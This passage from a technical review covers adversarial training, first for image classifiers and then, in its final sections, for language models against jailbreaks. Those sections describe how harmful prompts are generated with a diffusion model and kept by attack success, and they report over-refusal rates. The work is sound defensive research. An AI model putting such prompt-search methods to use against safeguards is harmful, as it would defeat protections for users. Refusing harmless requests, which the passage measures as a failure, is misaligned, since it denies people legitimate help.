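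Compared with the two-step baseline, DAJAT raised clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points. It raised robust accuracy by 1 to 2 points on the CIFAR datasets and by 5 points on ImageNette. A DAJAT epoch took about as long as a ten-step TRADES epoch, because DAJAT runs a two-step attack on three versions of each image.

DAJAT's gain in clean accuracy is better supported than its gain in robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step TRADES for 200 epochs reached 81.99% clean and 51.45% robust accuracy. DAJAT's robust accuracy after 110 epochs was almost the same. With 200 epochs and more attack steps, DAJAT reached 52.50% robust accuracy.

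It is also unclear how much of the robust gain comes from the complex operations. Addepalli and colleagues ran a control that used only crops and flips for both versions of each image. It reached 83.93% clean and 49.88% robust accuracy in one table of their paper, but 83.69% and 51.30% in another, perhaps because the settings differed. The corresponding runs with AutoAugment reached 85.60% and 51.27% in the first table, and 84.94% and 51.23% in the second. AutoAugment thus added 1.3 to 1.7 points of clean accuracy, but its gain in robust accuracy was 1.4 points in the first table and essentially none in the second.

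### Combining image operations with extra images

Extra images reduce the need for image operations, because both make the training data more varied. Rebuffi and colleagues tested the combination by repeating their CutMix experiments with the 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images:

| Network and budget | Clean, padded crops | Robust, padded crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, CutMix |
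|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.42% | 63.05% | 89.90% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.51% | 65.88% | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 94.01% | 80.08% | 94.96% | 80.96% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ2 128/255 | 94.19% | 81.04% | 95.74% | 82.23% |

Without the extra photographs, CutMix raised robust accuracy by about 3 points at 8/255. With them, it lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by 1 point and raised the larger network's by only 0.7 points. The larger network's clean accuracy still rose by 1.7 points, at least as much as without the photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that the smaller network lacked the capacity to use both the extra photographs and the altered images.

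The robust gain from CutMix would probably also be small with millions of generated images. CutMix helps mainly by preventing the robust overfitting that makes weight averaging less effective, and in Wang, Pang and colleagues' experiments half a million generated images were enough to prevent that overfitting. This is an inference from smaller experiments. A very large network might still gain clean accuracy from CutMix, as the WRN-70-16 did.

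Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging still raised robust accuracy when the 500,000 extra photographs had already eliminated overfitting.

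## Choosing and blending the adversarial examples

Cropping, mixing and similar operations change a training image before the attack perturbs it. Researchers can also change what the network learns from by changing the attack itself. They can choose where the search for a perturbation starts and how far it goes, blend the result with another image, and decide how many unaltered images to include. Most of these changes aim to raise clean accuracy without extra images, and some make training faster. Many of the reported gains were measured only with PGD, and they often shrink under AutoAttack.

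### Starting points and catastrophic overfitting

Training with one FGSM step takes little compute, but the network can overfit to FGSM examples, as Mądry and colleagues saw. The overfitting can be sudden, with accuracy against PGD dropping to almost zero within about an epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this catastrophic overfitting and found that a better starting point for the FGSM step can prevent it. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

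| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
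| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A network can resist FGSM and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Suppose the score for the correct class, which has to stay positive, is 2 − 12t + 12t² when the attacker has used a fraction t of the budget. The score falls steeply at t = 0, so FGSM moves in that direction and jumps to t = 1. The score there is 2, the same as for the unaltered image, so the training loss is low. Halfway along, the score is −1. An attack with steps of a quarter of the budget causes an error on its first step, where the score is −0.25.

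A random start makes training cover more of the space between the image and the edge of the budget. If the direction of the step doesn't depend on the start, a step of 10/255 leaves a pixel short of the edge about 38% of the time. A step of 16/255 takes every pixel to the edge wherever it started, as in plain FGSM, and the network trained with it also collapsed. That network had the highest clean accuracy in the table, so a rise in clean accuracy during one-step training can be a sign that the training is failing.

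In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts stop working at larger perturbation budgets, and argued that they help mainly by shrinking the average perturbation. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions throughout the budget, so that a single step still approximates the worst perturbation well.

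An attack can start from an earlier perturbation instead of a random one. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) kept each batch for several consecutive updates and used the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation then carries over to the next batch, even though the images are different. In the comparison by Wong, Rice and Kolter, this kind of start gave 1.6 points less robust accuracy and 0.7 points more clean accuracy than a random start with the same step size.

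A perturbation from the same image in an earlier epoch should be a better guide. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared both sources in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*. They got the best results by accumulating each image's perturbations over all earlier epochs, which also prevented catastrophic overfitting.

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, used old adversarial examples as additional training data instead of starting points. They save the examples from the last K epochs and add this term to the TRADES loss:

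Σ βₖ · KL( f(x), f(x′ₖ) ) · (1 − p(y | x′ₖ))

Here x′ₖ is the example saved in epoch k, βₖ is its weight, and p(y | x′ₖ) is the probability that the current network gives the correct class. The last factor concentrates training on old examples that fool the network again. In a two-dimensional test problem, Mahdi and colleagues found that updating the network on one epoch's adversarial examples increased its error on the previous epoch's examples.

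They report strong robustness and higher clean accuracy than existing methods on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. But the old examples lie within the same perturbation budget as the new ones, so a perfect attack on the current weights would produce examples at least as harmful. Any benefit must come from PGD's imperfect search or from more stable updates.

### Stopping the attack early

PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, even after the network has already misclassified the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed stopping soon after the first error. Their method, Friendly Adversarial Training, replaces the usual attack with this procedure:

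1. Start from the image and allow at most K steps, plus a count τ of extra steps after the first error.
2. Before each step, check whether the network classifies the current version correctly.
3. If it does, take an ordinary PGD step.
4. If it doesn't and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one and take another step.
5. If it doesn't and τ is zero, stop and train on the current version.

If the network first misclassifies an image after three steps, that image gets three steps in total when τ = 0 and five when τ = 2. An image that the network never misclassifies gets all K steps. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD.

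The three-input linear classifier from the FGSM example shows the effect. Its score for the original input is 0.4, and each step of 0.02 lowers the score by 0.12. Five steps use the whole budget of 0.1 and end at −0.2, but with τ = 0 the attack stops after the fourth step, at −0.08. For a more fragile input with a score of 0.1, the full attack would end at −0.5, while the early-stopped attack ends at −0.02 after one step, using a fifth of the budget.

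Full-strength attacks reduce clean accuracy most when they are applied to fragile images. A full attack pushes such an image far into a region occupied by another class. To classify it correctly, the network has to move its decision boundary into that region, which makes it worse at classifying the unaltered images there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a network's internal features for two CIFAR-10 classes overlapped heavily with 20 PGD steps but stayed mostly apart when the attack was stopped early.

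Early stopping also increases attack strength during training without a hand-designed schedule. At first, one or two steps are enough to fool the network, but the average number of steps rises as the network becomes more robust. Earlier methods raised the difficulty by a chosen rule. Curriculum adversarial training increased the number of PGD steps over time, and dynamic adversarial training used a measure of how close the attack was to converging.

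The CIFAR-10 results below use a test budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. The first group used a WRN-32-10, and the TRADES group used a WRN-34-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| Dynamic adversarial training | 85.03% | 48.70% |
| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
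| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Friendly TRADES, training budget 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| Friendly TRADES, training budget 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

With the usual perturbation budget in training, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and barely changed accuracy under PGD. When the training budget exceeded 0.06 (about 15/255), ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 largely failed, while the early-stopped version kept learning. However, the baselines are other groups' published figures, so differences in the training recipe may explain part of the gain.

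The friendly method shows little improvement over TRADES under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a WRN-34-10 trained with it at 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. The listed clean accuracy is close to that of the version trained at 16/255, so this result doesn't test the more accurate version trained at 8/255. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off above τ = 2. Choosing τ is therefore another way to balance the two accuracies, much like choosing β in TRADES.

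### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, changed how far the attack may go instead of when it stops. Every training image has its own budget, which the training program stores and revises once per epoch. If an image's stored budget is 8/255 and the increment is 1/255, the update works as follows:

1. Attack the image with a budget of 9/255. If the network still classifies it correctly, choose 9/255.
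2. Otherwise, attack with 8/255 and choose that budget if the network withstands it.
3. Otherwise, choose 7/255.
4. Move the stored budget part of the way towards the chosen one. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, a choice of 9/255 raises the stored budget to 8.1/255.

Training then perturbs each image using PGD within that image's own budget. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack stay unperturbed. All images share one budget for about the first ten epochs on the CIFAR sets, because almost every attack succeeds against an untrained network and individual budgets would shrink too quickly.

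The budgets broadly matched what people see. Images with small budgets were often ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 made them look like another class. Images with large budgets had an obvious subject that was still recognizable after the same perturbation.

The next table gives robust accuracy under 1,000 PGD steps with two restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed budget | Robust, fixed budget | Clean, adaptive budgets | Robust, adaptive budgets |
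|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 42.36% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.85% | 44.84% | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 19.91% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 59.58% | 25.49% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, and robust accuracy changed by −2.8 to +1.7. (Another table in the paper gives 90.67% instead of 91.34% for the WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10.) The one robust gain is doubtful. When Balaji and colleagues attacked the same network with adversarial examples made against an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for the network trained with a fixed budget. A more robust network should withstand these transferred examples better too.

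On ImageNet, the effect of adaptive budgets on robust accuracy depends on the size of the attack. A ResNet-50 trained with a fixed budget of 16/255 had 50.99% clean accuracy, and adaptive budgets raised this to 62.71%. They also raised accuracy under an attack of 4/255 from 50.89% to 61.52%, but lowered it under an attack of 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%. These attacks succeed only if the model predicts one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the figures are not comparable with RobustBench's.

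None of these tests used AutoAttack. Max-margin adversarial training, which also adapts the budget to each image, does badly under it. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list the method at 60.60% clean and 18.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Their own PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 56.56% and 25.02%. The adaptive method has 4 points more clean accuracy and almost 7 points less robust accuracy, but the two results come from different training recipes.

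GAIRAT takes the opposite approach and gives fragile images more weight in training, but it isn't obviously better. Wang, Ye and colleagues report that it reaches 58.43% clean and 17.54% robust accuracy on the same dataset and network.

### Images close to the decision boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much images near the decision boundary contribute to robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and left misclassified images unperturbed. Among the correctly classified images, they picked out those that the network misclassified under a perturbation budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one. For these images, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or removed it.

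Robust accuracy hardly changed in either case, but clean accuracy did, and a small perturbation gave better results than none. Reducing the perturbations only on the other images severely damaged robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues concluded that full-strength attacks on boundary images complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images.

The comparison is uneven because images that fail at a tenth of the budget are probably a small part of the training set. Changing how a network trains on a small group would have a limited effect whichever images were in it. A control with a random group of the same size would show whether the group's size or the choice of images explains the result.

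Their training method, RAAT, has two parts. The first uses the weak budget of 0.8/255 for any image that an attack of that size can fool, and the full 8/255 for the rest. The second part is a penalty on inconsistent predictions:

1. Make two versions of the image with random crops and flips, and attack each one.
2. Blend the two attacked versions pixel by pixel in a random proportion.
3. Blend the network's predictions for the two unattacked versions in the same proportion.
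4. Penalise the difference between that blend and the network's prediction for the blended image.

If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two unattacked versions, the target for an equal blend of the attacked versions is 0.8. This is meant to make predictions change gradually as the input changes, as long as the predicted class stays the same. RAAT applies this penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly.

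The comparison below includes Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains a model to make consistent predictions for two attacked versions of an image. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92%, 46.74% | 79.67%, 47.62% | 83.42%, 47.72% | 83.69%, 47.94% |
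| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49%, 50.96% | 85.35%, 51.88% | 86.90%, 50.83% | 87.54%, 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56%, 25.02% | 55.39%, 24.51% | 58.53%, 25.39% | 58.53%, 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95%, 27.27% | 59.51%, 27.71% | 60.84%, 27.74% | 59.89%, 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32%, 17.07% | 46.75%, 16.60% | 46.54%, 17.60% | 46.77%, 17.88% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79%, 20.00% | 51.14%, 20.02% | 50.12%, 20.64% | 49.32%, 21.30% |

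RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain PGD training in all but one case, with robust gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Its advantage over Cons-AT is much smaller. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it led by 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 in robust accuracy, about as much as the results vary between runs. The method looks better under weaker attacks: on the same network, its robust gain over PGD training was 2.7 points against a ten-step PGD attack and 1.2 against AutoAttack.

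Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe that averages the weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 variant trained this way reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.5.

### Hard examples and softer labels

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that some training images reduce robustness. They counted how often a network misclassified each unaltered CIFAR-10 image during training and called the most frequently misclassified ones hard. They then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 images and measured robust accuracy at 8/255.

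| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| The 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| The 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues attributed this to memorisation. A network trained on the hardest 5,000 images could classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack, but one trained without them classified almost none correctly. A network that had never trained on the easy images still classified many of them correctly under attack.

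A test with small training sets gave a similar result. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean test accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reached 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing. On the easiest images, it reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy.

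Part of the reason is that an attack raises the probability of the wrong class more for hard images than for easy ones. If an attack lowers every score of a logistic classifier by 0.4, that probability rises from 1.8% to 2.7% for an easy image with a score of 4, and from 38% to 48% for a hard one with a score of 0.5. The hard image's influence on the weights grows correspondingly.

Removing images requires a cut-off, and the best one changes with the dataset and the attack budget. Lee and colleagues therefore kept all the images and gave the hard ones softer labels. If s is an image's difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1, the correct class gets

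1 − (1 − λ) · s

and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.6, the easiest image keeps a label of 100%, one of medium difficulty gets 80%, and the hardest gets 60%. The network trains normally for 90 epochs while the program measures difficulty, and the softer labels apply after that, shortly before robust overfitting would normally begin.

The robust accuracies below come from adaptive auto attack, a strong automated attack with the same purpose as AutoAttack. The network is a WRN-28-10.

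| Dataset and training | Clean, normal labels | Robust, normal labels | Clean, softer labels | Robust, softer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.19% | 51.80% | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.66% | 54.08% | 85.36% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 62.88% | 27.36% | 62.95% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.78% | 28.05% | 63.32% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, PGD | 92.96% | 35.20% | 92.94% | 42.01% |
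| SVHN, TRADES | 91.84% | 47.46% | 92.33% | 49.05% |

Softer labels raised robust accuracy by 1 to 7 points and mostly left clean accuracy unchanged. Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, had almost no effect on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it matters that the softening depends on difficulty. For PGD training on SVHN, a weak attack again overstated the gain, which was almost 24 points under a PGD test (from 52.88% to 76.53%) but 7 under the stronger attack.

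The gain was smaller in networks that already had other protection against overfitting. When Lee and colleagues added softer labels to robust self-training with unlabelled images, robust accuracy rose from 57.26% to 57.81% and clean accuracy fell from 84.82% to 84.43%.

These results partly agree with the experiment on boundary images. In both, fragile images added little or nothing to robustness but affected clean accuracy. The results differ on whether training on such images does harm, perhaps because the two groups of images are different. The hard images include many that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and Wang, Ye and colleagues had already stopped perturbing those.

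### Blending clean and attacked images

MixUp can also be applied after the attack, as in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019). For each batch, this method computes one loss on blends of unaltered images and another on blends of attacked images, then trains on the average of the two. The labels blend in the same proportion as the pixels, as in ordinary MixUp.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.57% with ordinary training, 87.68% with adversarial training and 93.55% with interpolated adversarial training. Interpolation recovered about three quarters of the lost clean accuracy, and Lamb and colleagues reported that robustness stayed about the same. However, their tests used FGSM and PGD and predated AutoAttack.

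In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (2020), Lee, Lee and Yoon blended an image x with a perturbed version of itself. They extended the adversarial perturbation δ beyond the budget, typically to twice its length, and called the end point x + 2δ the adversarial vertex. They trained the network on random points along the line from the image to the vertex, with labels that become less certain toward the vertex. If the image is labeled 100% cat and the vertex 10% for each of ten classes, the midpoint x + δ is labeled 55% cat and 5% for each of the others.

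A network trained this way learns to lose confidence gradually as the perturbation grows toward the limit of the budget. Lee, Lee and Yoon reported over 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 58% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES. If this gain held under AutoAttack, it would be unusually large for a method without extra data.

PGD results alone are weak evidence of robustness for methods that make a model's confidence change gradually, because PGD's gradients can then be small or misleading even where an adversarial example exists. Adversarial interpolation training, a related method that perturbs images towards other images and softens their labels, had a published robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered that to 36.45%, with 90.25% clean accuracy. This doesn't show that the other two methods fail in the same way.

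### Helper examples

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) also trained on points beyond the budget, but gave them a definite label from another class. They found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary much farther from some images than the budget requires, and that this excess margin reduces clean accuracy.

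To limit it, they add a helper example for each image, which they construct in three steps:

1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ for the image x, as in TRADES.
2. Double it to get the helper example x + 2δ.
3. Label the helper with the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for x + δ.

The ordinary network is easy to fool, so its prediction for x + δ is often wrong. Suppose x shows a cat and the ordinary network classifies x + δ as a dog. TRADES trains the robust network to predict "cat" at x + δ, and the helper trains it to predict "dog" at x + 2δ. The boundary should then fall between one and two times the budget, instead of at three or four times.

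*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the helper's loss as an extra term in the TRADES objective. An adjustable weight controls how strongly this term pulls the boundary back. The label "dog" may seem wrong to a person, since x + 2δ usually still looks like a cat, but training on it gives a boundary that leaves more room for real dogs.

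*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists AutoAttack results for training with helper examples and no generated images. A ResNet-18 reaches 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy, and a WRN-34-10 reaches 86.12% and 51.75%. The WRN-34-10 has 1.2 points more clean accuracy and 1.3 points less robust accuracy than the published TRADES model of the same size. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Ye and colleagues list more favourable figures for a ResNet-18, with 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for helper examples and 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES.

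The method looks better with generated images. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 trained with helper examples and a million DDPM images at 88.16% clean and 60.97% robust accuracy. The WRN-28-10 trained with as many DDPM images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has about the same robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower. The two training recipes also differ in other ways.

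### Adversarial examples in aid of clean accuracy

Adversarial training can also mix clean images with adversarial ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave equal weight to both in 2014. A larger share of clean images usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy.

AdvProp also uses an equal mix, but its goal is the highest possible accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) treated adversarial examples as extra training data. Simply mixing the two kinds of image lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. They attributed this to batch normalisation, because clean and attacked images have different feature statistics and the shared layers have to compromise between them.

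AdvProp therefore gives each kind its own normalisation layers:

1. Attack a batch of images, using the normalisation layers reserved for attacked images.
2. Compute the loss on the unaltered batch with the main normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked batch with the reserved ones.
4. Add the two losses and update all the weights, most of which both kinds of image share.

After training, the network classifies images using the main layers, without the reserved ones. DAJAT later adapted this design to separate simple and complex image augmentations.

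AdvProp raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, rose by 7.0 points, and the network also made fewer errors on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. A larger version, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% clean accuracy without extra photographs. Smaller networks did better with weaker attacks, probably because they had less capacity to learn from both clean and adversarial images.

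None of those tests measures robust accuracy, since corruptions and unusual photographs are not attacks within a budget. The network also runs with the normalisation layers for unaltered images, not the ones it learned for attacked images. AdvProp shows that adversarial examples need not lower clean accuracy when the network can process them separately, but an attacker's images are not labelled to show which layers should process them.

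## Extra training data for robust language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes free text, so researchers need other measures instead of clean and robust accuracy. A robust language model refuses harmful requests however someone phrases them. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The counterpart of clean accuracy is usefulness on ordinary requests, which falls if the model gets more questions wrong or refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

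Attackers also have more freedom with language models than with image classifiers. An altered photograph of a cat must still look like a cat, because otherwise the new label isn't an error. An attack on a language model, often called a jailbreak, can use any text, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt.

### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker who submits real text can replace or add tokens but can't change one slightly, and searching through the combinations is slow. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, ran such a search during training and needed 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and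 colleagues, 2024) instead perturbed the embeddings with ten gradient steps, much like PGD on pixels, which took 20 passes. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, but models trained on them also became more resistant to attacks made of real text.

Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely, and training then minimises

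−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(answer | ordinary request)

Here x is the embedded harmful request. The last term uses ordinary conversations from a public collection called UltraChat, without any attack.

A model that refuses everything does very well on the first two terms of the loss, and only the third penalises it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. They also limited how much training could lower the probability of the harmful answer, because models that gave it a very low probability tended to stop answering harmless requests.

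Training on ordinary conversations doesn't prevent over-refusal if the harmful requests are too uniform. R2D2 used the same seven-to-one mix, but its model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote as plain commands. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands too, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. The lack of variety also made the model less robust, since polite phrasing got it to answer a harmful request it had otherwise refused.

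CAT made over-refusal less common but didn't eliminate it. After CAT, Mistral-7B still answered all 40 harmless requests, while the share that Phi-3-Mini answered fell from 97.5% to 65%. Standard exam benchmarks may not show such losses because researchers usually run them without the chat format that people use. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them.

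### Unrepresentative data and imperfect attacks

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, divided a language model's robust error into two parts. The first arises because the attack used in training doesn't find the worst perturbation of each prompt, and the second because the training prompts don't represent the prompts that people actually write. CAT's embedding attack reduces the first part, but a model trained on a small, fixed set of prompts can still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. Hu and colleagues linked this failure to Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning needs more examples.

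Hu and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of harmful prompt. An optimised string of characters usually works on only one model, whereas a natural prompt that often precedes a harmful answer tends to work on many, because the models all learned from much the same text. They wanted to train on a wide variety of natural prompts.

### Sampling prompts for a given response

Most language models write from left to right and learn how likely a response is, given a prompt. Finding varied prompts for a given response requires the reverse. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses jointly and can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can write a prompt to fit a response. Hu and colleagues used one called LLaDA-8B in a method they named distributional adversarial training (DAT):

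1. Take a harmful response from HarmBench, a public collection of test material, and leave the prompt blank.
2. Fill in the prompt 1,000 times with LLaDA.
3. Try each prompt on the model that is to be trained, score its answers for harmfulness with another language model, and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
4. Run CAT on the kept prompts, perturbing their embeddings for 20 or 40 steps.

This produced 1,600 training prompts, selected from about 100,000. To keep the model useful, half the training data were UltraChat conversations, and a KL term kept the model's predictions on them close to the original model's.

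A theorem supports the use of generated prompts. If the robust loss never exceeds M in size, then

|R_true − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

R_true is the average robust loss over the prompts that actually accompany harmful responses, and R_generated is the average over generated prompts. ε is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any group of prompts under the two distributions. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, R_true and R_generated differ by at most 1.

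The guarantee is weak in practice. Hu and colleagues didn't measure ε, and it could be close to its maximum of 1 for whole prompts, because small differences at each word add up. At ε = 1 the bound is 2M, the full range of the loss. The theorem also assumes that training uses the generated prompts unfiltered, but DAT keeps only 16 in every 1,000. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

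### Robustness and usefulness with DAT

Hu and colleagues tested two open models from 2024, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 harmful requests. Besides CAT, the baselines were:

- latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the network's hidden layers instead of the embeddings;
- circuit breakers, which retrain the network to redirect internal states that lead to harmful answers;
- the method of *MixAT* (2025), which starts the embedding attack from a paraphrase of the request, in a version that also trains on optimised strings.

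One of the five test attacks used prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives that attack's success rate, the highest success rate among the other four, and the share of requests for which at least one of the five succeeded. It also shows how many prompts the model answered from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Diffusion attack | Strongest other attack | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
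|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 88% | 13% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT | 94% | 15% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 92% | 56% | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 77% | 4% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 32% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
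| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| CAT | 92% | 14% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 75% | 5% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| DAT | 14% | 5% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

Compared with CAT, DAT reduced the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 88% to 36% on Llama3-8B, with the same XSTest score. On Qwen2.5-14B that share fell from 93% to 18%, but the share of XSTest prompts the model answered also fell by 8 points. The two Qwen2.5-14B runs differed in the number of attack steps (40 for DAT and 20 for CAT) as well as in the extra prompts.

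Most of the improvement comes from the diffusion attack, which samples its prompts much as DAT samples its training data. None of the baselines had trained on such prompts. Against the strongest other attack on Llama3-8B, DAT's 8% is slightly better than CAT's 13% and slightly worse than MixAT's 4%, but with only 100 requests, differences this small could be due to chance. DAT clearly protects against prompts from a diffusion model, but the table is much weaker evidence that it protects against natural-language attacks in general.

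The embedding attack is still necessary. Training on diffusion prompts alone protected well against the diffusion attack, but random variations of the request succeeded 88% of the time.

Robustness depended on both the number and the choice of prompts. Training on 16 diffusion prompts per response instead of one lowered the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed around 40%. Hu and colleagues also trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000, which fail even against the original model. At equal XSTest scores, the attack succeeded 61% of the time after this training, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective prompts. Training on one effective prompt per response also gave more robustness than training on 16 ineffective ones.

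The extra prompts didn't restore usefulness, although extra images usually raise clean accuracy. On Llama3-8B, CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT all left the model answering about 45% of XSTest prompts, down from 66%. Circuit breakers did better, but their training data included XSTest. One likely reason for the drop is that every added prompt should be refused, so the new data add no examples of harmless requests. Hu and colleagues could trade some of the added robustness for usefulness by changing the weight of the KL term and the number of attack steps. With settings that brought its XSTest score close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust to the diffusion attack as earlier methods.

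### Over-refusal with other training data

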